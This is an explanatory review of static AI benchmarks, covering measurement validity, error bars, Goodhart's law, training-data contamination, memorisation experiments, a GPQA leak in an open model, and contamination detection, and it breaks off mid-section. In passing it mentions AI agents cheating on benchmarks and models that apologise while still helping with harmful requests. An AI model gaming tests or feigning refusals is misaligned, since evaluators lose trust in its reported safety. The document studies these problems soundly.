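# Static AI benchmarks and leaderboard gaming, and why fixed question sets are weak evidence of safety

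## What a fixed benchmark is and what its score can show

A static benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring rule that evaluators reuse for every AI model they test. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission review of about 100 critical studies, notes that the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

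### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K is a well-known benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. A question in its style might be, "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" The metric, meaning the rule that turns answers into a number, is exact match. The model earns a point only if its final answer matches the one in the answer key, here 26, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K to distinguish the task (answering short word problems) from the phenomenon people care about (multi-step mathematical reasoning). Whether success at the task is good evidence about the phenomenon is open to argument, and measurement specialists call this question construct validity.

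Even exact-match scoring needs software to extract the model's answer before comparing it with the key, because a model might reply "twenty-six", or reach 26 and then mention the 70 rolls sold. That software is part of the harness, which is all the software, prompts, tools and settings that an evaluator uses to run a model on a benchmark. The harness also determines whether the model sees worked examples first, whether it may use a calculator and how long it may reason. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI testing bodies, warns that a prompt which suits a model badly gives little information about what that model could do. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, so two companies can publish different scores for the same model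 on the same questions without either having made a mistake.

The last part is the leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the whole arrangement to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which in the late 1980s needed a way to tell whether the AI work it funded was making progress. DARPA published data for building the systems and scored them on data the builders had not seen.

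### Why the questions have to be unseen

That last precaution is hard to keep with a language model because of how developers train it. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection taken mostly from the web, and the training process slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

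Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen at every stage of training. For example, a pretraining crawl may collect a benchmark that someone has posted on a website, or a fine-tuning set of maths problems may borrow from it. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a major potential source that researchers have largely overlooked. According to the technical report on two NVIDIA models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers checked their fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data against 30 benchmarks and removed 14,793 items from the former and 5,878 from the latter, 20,671 in total. The removed items were only about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 1,808 benchmark questions, 6% of those checked, across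 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

Suppose the baker question and its answer were in the training data, and the model replies 26. It may have multiplied and subtracted, or it may have recalled the answer, and the reply would look the same either way. If developers had held the question out, keeping it out of everything the model was trained on, recalling it couldn't explain a right answer. A right answer would then be evidence that the model used a method that should also work on new questions, which is what the evaluator wanted to find out.

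Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions that together let a score on the test stand in for performance on unseen questions from the same source:

- the model is independent of the test data;
- the test questions are independent random draws from the population of questions that the evaluator cares about;
- there are enough of them.

They add that weaker versions are sometimes enough, but with a wider margin of error. Benchmarks quite often fail the second condition. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on questions that were readily available. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME would therefore not predict how well it handles large numbers.

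The first condition can fail even when no question leaks. A post on Google's public-policy blog explains how this happens in machine-learning competitions. Once a team changes its model in response to a score on the hidden data, the model depends on that data, and its score can keep rising while its true performance does not. Statisticians therefore advised keeping test sets locked away. As the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recounts in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, machine-learning researchers put them on the internet instead. For years this did less damage than theory predicted, at least to model rankings. Hardt thinks training on the web has changed this, because evaluators no longer know what a model has seen, and a worse model may score higher just because it was better prepared for the test.

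A model's absolute score may not hold up on a new set of similar test items. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, the leading image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, by following the original procedure for collecting pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how the two sets were collected rather than to over-tuning to the old one. That is still a concern, because the differences remained despite a deliberate attempt to copy the original method.

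### How much of a score is luck

Even with clean questions, a test is only a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from a much larger imaginary pool and asks how far the score might stray from the model's average over that pool. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model gets 80% of 500 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. A rival model's score of 82% on the same test is not enough to show that it is better. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

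The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of its questions. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP tripled. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the method altogether.

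The problem is worst at a perfect score, which is what developers hope for in safety testing. If a model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test, then p = 1 and the formula gives an error of zero, as if the result were certain. But an exact calculation shows that a model that fails on 0.6% of such requests would still refuse all 500 about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would fail about 6,000 times in a million requests.

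Few benchmark papers report any of this. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The standard error does not cover everything that can be wrong with a score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models in its data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The standard error links the two only if the model did not depend on the questions. If a model scores 95% on 10,000 leaked questions, the formula gives a standard error of 0.2 points, even though 95% may be far too high an estimate of the model's generalized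 accuracy.

### Goodhart's law

The threats to a score described so far are accidental, but people also try to raise scores deliberately. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. People usually shorten this to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

An early and fairly clean test came from schools. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Daniel Koretz and colleagues studied a large, high-poverty urban school district in the United States that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with a similar one. According to the education magazine Tes, mathematics scores at the end of third grade immediately fell by half an academic year. The old scores had probably reflected a good deal of familiarity with the old test, since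 one year's eight-year-olds were unlikely to know half a year less arithmetic than the previous year's. The researchers did not, for the most part, suspect cheating. They thought it more likely that teachers had fitted their lessons to the test, and wrote that publishing such scores "creates an illusion of successful accountability".

The old scores counted right answers correctly but were wrong as estimates of how much mathematics the children knew, and nobody could tell without a second test. A developer who chooses training data because it raises a benchmark score is in much the same position as those teachers, and may be just as sincere.

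### From "can do" to "will not do harm"

A score on a capability benchmark such as GSM8K is evidence that a model can do a certain kind of task. If the model got 80% of the questions right and had not seen them before, it can solve problems like these, even though it missed the other 20%.

In a common design for safety benchmarks, the evaluator sends the model a list of harmful requests and computes the refusal rate, the share that the model declines. People take a high rate to mean that the model will not do harm, which is a claim about all the requests that are not on the list. No number of refusals can prove that claim, but a single harmful reply refutes it, so a bad score can be informative when a good one is not.

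Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They observe that a more capable model can be more dangerous, since GPT-5 may be able to help with a weapon design that GPT-2 could not have produced. A weak model can therefore look harmless only because it is incompetent. They also found that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between degrees of harm. A pass-or-fail test deducts one point for an insulting joke and the same for a working poison recipe.

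### Four steps from a safety score to a safety claim

Suppose a developer reports that its assistant refused 98% of 500 harmful requests, and concludes that the assistant is safe to release. The conclusion needs four things to be true:

1. The score is accurate.
2. The score holds for unseen prompts of the same kind.
3. The score holds for real use.
4. The model tested is the model deployed.

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that a score can reflect only the properties somebody checked. For example, a grader that identifies refusals by looking for an apology will record a refusal even when the model apologises and then helps.

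Step 2 repeats the held-out argument. A model can learn to decline these 500 requests, or requests worded like them, and still comply with the same request when it is phrased differently.

Step 3 moves from the test to real use, where people ask for different things in different proportions. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. They multiplied each failure rate by how often such requests appear in a collection of real chatbot conversations. The estimated exposure was about 1 query in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, a sevenfold difference despite the similar refusal rates. This estimate accounts for how often people ask, but not for what they do with the reply. In a passage of *International AI Safety Report 2026* quoted in Computer Weekly's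 *Second ever international AI safety report published*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a general problem they call an "evaluation gap".

Step 4 can fail because companies update models and wrap them in instructions, search tools and databases that the test may not have included. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) treats a base model, the same model connected to a database, and a finished application as three different objects, even when they share a product name.

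Reynolds's main argument is about the connections between steps. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. Suppose also that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that has to find the texts itself. Both findings can be sound while the lawyers' final memos are still seriously wrong one time in five, because the application sometimes misses the controlling case. The two studies covered different aspects of "legal work", and neither checked for omissions.

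Doubt also accumulates with each step in the chain. Someone who is 90% confident of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% confident that all four hold (0.9⁴). A firm can sometimes avoid this chain by sampling its own requests and counting the failures in its finished work. This gives it direct evidence about that one use without the benchmark, but tells it little about how the model behaves for anyone else.

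## How test questions reach training data and raise scores

Test questions can get into a model's training data without anyone meaning to cheat. Benchmark authors and AI developers draw on many of the same websites and code archives, and developers collect far more text than they can read.

### The routes in

Web crawls are the most obvious way for test questions to reach training data. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the developers of GPT-3 and Llama 3 both found benchmark questions in their training data. Llama 3's developers estimated that the overlap might have added up to 8 percentage points to its score on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 concluded that contamination had very little effect on its results overall, but outside researchers have often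 disputed this.

Other benchmarks take their questions from material that AI developers already train on. SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs, takes its problems from open-source repositories that many of them use as training data, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

Test questions also get into the smaller, curated datasets that developers use in the later stages of training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. The reinforcement-learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team, which reports scores on ZebraLogic, has since fixed the error.

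Synthetic data is harder to check for test questions. Developers now often have a language model write training questions, and they may give it existing questions to imitate. If those examples came from a benchmark, the new questions can repeat the test's content in different words. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which is mainly about cheating by AI agents, cites earlier findings that datasets derived from benchmarks can contaminate a model even when no text matches exactly.

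Finally, developers include benchmark material in training data on purpose. Many benchmarks have a set of training questions that anyone may use and a set of test questions that should stay out of training. Some developers reword the training questions and add them to their data, which is legitimate as long as none of the questions come from the test set.

### What copies of a test do to a small model

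To measure how much leaked test questions raise a model's score, researchers have to train the same model with and without them. Doing this repeatedly with a large model is too expensive, so they use small ones. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed the web text used for training with 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics with worked solutions.

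With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored close to zero, about the same as clean models. Near 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum.

A hundred copies of the MATH test set is a lot of data for models of this size. The copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and a fifth of the smallest model's, since one copy is about 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

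Scores are a coarse measure, so the researchers also tracked loss. To compute it, they took the probability that the model gave to each correct next token of a reference solution, took minus its logarithm, and averaged over the tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. For each number of copies, R, they fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

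Here C is the computation used for training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. C₀ sets the size of the part of the loss that more computation can remove, and α sets how fast that part shrinks. E is the loss that would remain after unlimited computation.

With no copies of the test in the training data, the estimated floor on loss was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.7% for the correct token (e^−3.594). With 316 copies, the floor was 0.0347, or about 97%. A single copy brought almost every model's loss below 3.594, the estimated floor for unlimited computation on clean text. That estimate is extrapolated from five small models, so it is no guide to how low a large clean model's loss can go.

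One copy lowered the loss without raising the score because a score depends on a whole solution, which a single mistake can spoil. This also explains why the results depended so heavily on temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so it reproduces a memorised solution exactly as long as the solution's next token is always the most probable. At temperature 1 it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A model that gives each memorised token a 97% chance would recite 100 tokens perfectly at temperature 0, but only about 5% of the time at temperature 1.

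Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell most on long solutions. The largest model trained on 316 copies of the test set lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues treat recitation as a survival problem. The loss on the t-th token of a solution roughly follows a constant plus A·t^(−α), so the model usually becomes surer of the next token the further it gets. (This α describes position within a solution, and is separate from the one in the training curve.) There are three cases:

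- If the constant is above zero, the model runs a steady risk of slipping at every token, and long solutions almost never survive.
- If the constant is near zero and α is 1 or less, the risk keeps shrinking but still adds up without limit, so the model slips eventually.
- If the constant is near zero and α is above 1, the total risk is finite, and even a very long solution keeps some chance of coming out whole.

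Raising the temperature lowers the effective α, which can break a recitation that was reliable at temperature 0.

### Memory without mathematics

The models that scored high at 100 copies had learned to reproduce particular strings of text rather than mathematics from the solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues tested for this with two altered versions of the problems. They changed the wording but kept the numbers in one version, and changed only the numbers in the other. The models' scores collapsed on both. The best result on either version was 0.04%, or two problems out of 5,000, and it came from models that had seen no copies at all.

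Further training weakened the effect of contamination. The researchers trained some models for up to 16 times as long on fresh text, which lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones, because copies of the test became a smaller share of their training data. Larger models lost the advantage more readily. Extra training began to raise test loss at around 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

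Fine-tuning on MATH's own training problems also had mixed effects, helping models with fewer than 10 copies of the test set in their training data and hurting those with more. The contaminated models were apparently getting better at new problems while losing the solutions they had memorised, and for models this small the loss outweighed the gain. A drop in a benchmark score after fine-tuning can therefore be a sign that contamination is wearing off, although a developer would normally take it as bad news.

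These experiments cover only one benchmark and one model architecture, and Llama 3's largest version has over a thousand times as many parameters as the biggest model tested. More importantly, the small models could hardly do competition mathematics, so they could score only by reciting solutions. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can already solve many such problems. A half-remembered solution might help it with a problem it would otherwise narrowly miss, or it might learn a reusable method from the leaked solution. Testing models with no skill to build on can't reveal either effect. The threshold of 100 copies doesn't carry over to frontier models either, because the larger models in these experiments gained more from the same number of copies.

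### Dilution in longer training runs

The threshold also depends on the kind of test. Bordt and colleagues ran a similar experiment with seven multiple-choice benchmarks, inserting questions between 4 and 144 times into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Four repetitions raised the largest model's score from 52% to 68%, and 144 raised it to 95%. On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to rate the right option above a few wrong ones, not write out a solution.

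The main result of Bordt and colleagues is more reassuring. They measure training data in multiples of the "Chinchilla" budget of 20 tokens per parameter, named after the DeepMind model behind that rule of thumb. A model with 124 million parameters gained 18 points from 12 repetitions of the test questions when it trained on twice that budget. At 15 times the budget, the gain was within the margin of error.

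The advantage a model gains from seeing test questions can fade because the model forgets them as training continues. When the researchers inserted the questions early and then continued training on fresh text, even questions repeated 144 times gave no measurable gain after five more Chinchilla budgets. When they cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead, the advantage shrank but never reached zero.

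Researchers then inserted four copies of four benchmarks into the training data of a larger model, OLMo-7B, partway through training. Scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points on HellaSwag and PiQA and no significant gain on the other two.

Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, is part of the explanation. Each step multiplies every parameter by (1 − γλ), where γ is the learning rate at that step and λ is the strength of the decay. An early training example's direct contribution to the finished model is therefore multiplied by the factors from all later steps. By this calculation, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and the largest version of Llama 3 the first 10%. In the researchers' experiments, forgetting was faster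 than this calculation implies.

Many recent models train well beyond five Chinchilla budgets, so a few copies of a test early in pretraining probably have little effect on scores. But Bordt and colleagues also found that questions spread evenly through training were retained better than questions bunched at the beginning or the end. A popular benchmark quoted across the web would probably be spread evenly. Later training also gives little protection against leaks into fine-tuning or reinforcement-learning data, because little new text follows those stages.

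### Duplicates in meaning

In these experiments the leaked questions were exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, training items that differ in wording from a test question but teach how to solve it. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. Software converted each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test question, the researchers retrieved the closest matches and had another AI model judge whether they were real duplicates.

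Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every question in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. When checked against the researchers' own labels for 190 pairs, the judge used to identify duplicates wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates but missed 30% of the CodeForces items that covered only part of a test problem, so the true CodeForces rate is probably higher.

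The MBPP figure is less scandalous than it sounds. One of its questions asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise for people learning to program. A large collection of code almost certainly contains this exercise, and a model that learns from it has learned something useful. But an evaluator would be wrong to interpret the score as if the question were new to the model.

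Decontamination, the filtering of training data to remove copies of test questions, removed few of the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues had found. They tested several published filters. The most effective was GPT-4's, which looks for any shared string of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters combined removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures may somewhat understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and may have removed some of the easy cases. Still, filters that match strings cannot be expected to catch a reworded problem.

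Some developers have begun to check for similar meaning as well as matching text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using both string matching and a semantic assessment. That is manageable for a small training set. But Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end chips just to compute the embeddings for 260 gigabytes of data, and a full pretraining collection is many times larger.

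### Gains on questions the model never saw

To find out whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on both halves. As a control, they also tested it on a different benchmark meant to measure a related ability. Gains were largest on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The table shows accuracy in percent. The researchers tried several kinds of semantic duplicate for MuSR and ZebraLogic. For semantic duplicates, the table shows results for regenerated stories on MuSR and paraphrased puzzles on ZebraLogic.

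| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After exact copies (seen half / unseen half) | After semantic duplicates (seen half / unseen half) | Control test (before / after semantic duplicates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 | 28.3 / 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 / 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on questions it had seen no duplicates of any kind for, while its score on the control test hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, a gain that extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Fine-tuning on items that had embeddings close to MuSR's but weren't duplicates made little difference, so topic similarity doesn't explain the gain.

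Results on the other two benchmarks were less clear. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the ZebraLogic test set. On MBPP, the gain extended to the control test, a programming benchmark called HumanEval, where accuracy rose by almost 12 points. The model seems to have become better at writing short programs in general.

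The control tests are the weakest part of the argument. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control for MuSR, where guessing would give about 24%, and a test that a model can barely do is a poor way to detect improvement. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The tests therefore provide good evidence that gains spread within a benchmark, but only weak evidence that they don't extend beyond it.

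These experiments also used a high proportion of contaminated data. From the MBPP matches, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. In a further experiment at that rate, they fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples each, including four semantic duplicates of every question in half of MuSR. The contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained only on clean data.

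It is unclear how realistic this is. The rate comes from Python exercises, which are very common, while MuSR had no natural duplicates in the Olmo data that the researchers searched. They duplicated 125 questions at once, so 5% of the training examples were duplicates of test questions. For Olmo 3, the gap appeared only late in training, and part of it came from the clean model getting worse. The estimate has also varied between versions of the work. *Soft contamination*, an abstract on the website of Gavin Leech, one of the project's supervisors, gives 18 to 22 points. All three models showed the effect, so its direction seems reliable, but its size in a commercial model is unknown.

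Shallow generalisation is a different problem from the memorisation that Schaeffer and colleagues observed. Their contaminated models failed as soon as a problem changed, so a reworded test would reveal the memorisation. A model that has learned how MuSR stories work would pass both a reworded MuSR and new MuSR questions. Its score would be a fair estimate of how well it handles questions of that kind. The score would mislead only someone who took it as a measure of general reasoning, as people usually do. Spiesberger and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as a debunking of what language models can do.

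### Training on the test task

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training. For example, developers who know their model will be tested on four-option science questions might add thousands of practice questions in that format to its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons, because some models have trained on much more of this material than others.

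Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same task data before testing it, so that every model had the same preparation. Without this adjustment, newer models scored higher than older ones for the same amount of computation on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers dozens of academic subjects. With it, old and new models followed the same curve relating computation to score. Sudden jumps in ability at a certain model size, which researchers call emergence, also largely vanished.

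This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show how a model would do on a task that nobody had prepared it for. It also requires permission to fine-tune the model, which outsiders don't always have.

The boundary between semantic duplicates and practice on the test task is blurry. Each duplicate corresponds to one test question, but a model trained on enough of them learns the question type. The difference is mostly whether the training material was derived from the test questions, which can depend on a single mislabelled file.

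### The reworded GPQA questions

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, an open language model with about 32 billion parameters. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that, in the original results, Soofi S beat NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The two models have the same architecture. Within days of the release, people who examined the published training data found reworded GPQA test questions in it, in English and machine-translated German.

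The developers confirmed this and explained how it had happened. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset called QA-base, which they built by rewording the training questions of 25 standard benchmarks. They present this as an existing practice, comparing it to the paraphrased benchmark training data in Olmo 3 and the synthetic data that NVIDIA generated from benchmarks for Nemotron 3. By that account, they intended to train the model on the tasks being tested, but not on the test questions themselves.

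GPQA, however, is a single set of test questions, with none for training. Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, labels a single set "train" by default, and the consortium's software chose what to include by label. Droste and colleagues write that they were responsible for checking the label. When they audited the rest of QA-base, they found that the same mistake had let in three more benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They had not reported scores on any of the three.

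Nothing in the training run had revealed the leak. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose steadily from 32.3 to 43.4 during the phase that included the leaked questions, with no jump when they were added. Over the same period, its score rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, so the 11-point gain on GPQA Diamond looked ordinary.

Nobody has retrained Soofi S without the leaked questions, so the size of their effect is unknown. Soofi S beat Nemotron 3 Nano by 9.6 points on GPQA, but by only 1.1 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and it was 0.2 points behind on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This suggests that the leak caused much of the GPQA lead, although the two models' training data also differed in other ways.

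The developers added QA-base to Soofi S's training data only for the last quarter of training, and very little fresh text came after it. This limited the dilution that might have been expected from training for more than 40 Chinchilla budgets. QA-base as a whole made up only about 0.05% of the data in that last quarter.

Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages for all the models they had compared. The rankings they report did not change. To address the cause, they now check each dataset against a list of approved training material. They also screen their training data for runs of words shared with test questions, but evidence from Olmo 3 suggests this screening would miss most thoroughly reworded questions.

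According to The Decoder, the company Ellamind tested the model on questions it had kept private and confirmed the earlier results. Ellamind belongs to the consortium, so this was not an independent check. The Decoder also reports that Nicolas Flores-Herr, one of the project's advisers, argues that the episode shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the mistake only because the data was public.

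Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should report how far their training data overlaps with the tests they use. They found that most models have no public overlap figures, and that outsiders cannot calculate them without the training data. If the consortium had kept its data private, anyone who doubted the 43.4 figure would have had only the model's answers as evidence.

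## Detecting memorised questions, and the SWE-bench audits of 2026

Most developers keep their training data private, so a tester usually has to look for signs of contamination in how the model behaves. Every such method can miss contamination, and most can also flag a clean model.

### Searching the training data

The simplest check is n-gram overlap, which requires access to the training data. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and 13 is a common choice for n. The tester lists all the 13-grams in a test question, looks each one up in an index of the training data, and computes

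η = (13-grams that occur in the training data) / (all 13-grams in the question)

The tester then picks a threshold for η. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) counts a text as absent from the training data if η is below 20%. An earlier project set its threshold at 80%, so it counted texts that were mostly copies as absent.

A 25-word question contains thirteen 13-grams, all of which include the thirteenth word. If the copy in the training data differs in that one word, η falls from 100% to zero. *LastingBench* (2025) lists paraphrases among the cases that this kind of matching handles badly, and the Olmo 3 filters failed for the same reason.

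The check also produces false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test whose passages come from Wikipedia. Any model trained on Wikipedia will show a high overlap with SQuAD, even if the questions were not in its training data.

Benchmark authors can make copies easier to find by adding a canary string, a long random code, to every file. Developers can then discard any document that contains the code from their training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) urges them to do so strictly. Outsiders can test a model by giving it the first half of the code and asking for the rest. The code is too long to guess, so a model that completes it must have trained on a document that contained it. That document might only have been a web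 page about the benchmark, with no questions on it. Someone who copies the questions into a blog post may well leave out the code, and then neither the filter nor the prompt will detect the copy.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The tester runs the text through the model, records the probability the model gave each token, and combines these into a score such as the average loss. If the loss is low enough, the tester concludes that the model trained on the text. This requires token probabilities, which companies selling access to closed models do not always provide.

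But a text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict. One correction, called Zlib after a compression program, divides the loss by the size of the compressed text, since repetitive text is easy to both compress and predict.

Early detectors seemed to work better than they did. Researchers often took their "seen" texts from before a model's training cutoff (the date of its latest training data) and their "unseen" texts from after it. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) examined six datasets collected after the models were trained and found that a simple word-counting program could tell the two groups apart without using the model. A detector that did well on such data might only have been responding to newer words in the newer texts. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gave two reasons why the task is hard. A model trained on most texts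 only once may keep little trace of them, and an unseen text can share so many phrases with seen ones that the distinction blurs.

Shi and colleagues designed their benchmark to remove such differences. They used OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3 whose training data is also public, and matched the seen and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. A word-counting program now did no better than chance at telling the two apart. The best of 18 detection methods reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it ranked a random seen text above a random unseen one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest methods, tied for first place.

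GSM8K was an exception. The eight most effective methods had an average AUC of 0.88 on its questions, and the five best averaged close to 1 on the largest models. This is encouraging for anyone auditing a mathematics benchmark, but Shi and colleagues had a well-matched set of unseen questions to compare with. When they stopped matching the texts in other parts of the detection benchmark, the methods' AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, some up and some down.

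More accurate methods exist, but they are expensive. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that a strong method can clearly beat guessing on pretrained language models. The method requires training several other models for comparison, which few auditors could afford at the size of a commercial model.

A less demanding approach pools weak evidence from many questions. In dataset inference, the tester computes membership scores for the whole suspect benchmark and for a similar set that the model cannot have seen, then runs a statistical test on the difference. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested this method on OLMo 2, whose developers had trained it on the practice questions from GSM8K but not on those from MMLU or DROP. The study used each benchmark's test questions as the unseen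 set, and the method flagged the practice questions of all three benchmarks as training data at all three model sizes. It was apparently detecting differences in style or difficulty between practice and test questions.

They also tested CoDeC, a method that shows the model one question from a benchmark before measuring its confidence on another. The first question reveals the format, which should raise the confidence of a model new to the benchmark but do little for one that has memorised it. CoDeC could roughly separate training material from unfamiliar benchmarks, but it gave nearly the same scores to the seen and unseen parts of one dataset. Over 335 trials of three methods, Zarzecki and colleagues counted 201 correct results, or 60%. They used default settings, and careful tuning might do better, but an auditor of a closed model would have no confirmed examples of seen and unseen data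 to tune against.

### The order of the questions

The question-order test of Oren and colleagues comes with a guarantee about false alarms. A benchmark is usually a file of questions in a fixed but arbitrary order. The published order should be no more probable than any other to a model that never saw the file, but a model trained on it may have memorised which question follows which.

The tester joins the questions into one long text and records the probability that the model gives it. The tester then does the same for m shuffled copies and computes

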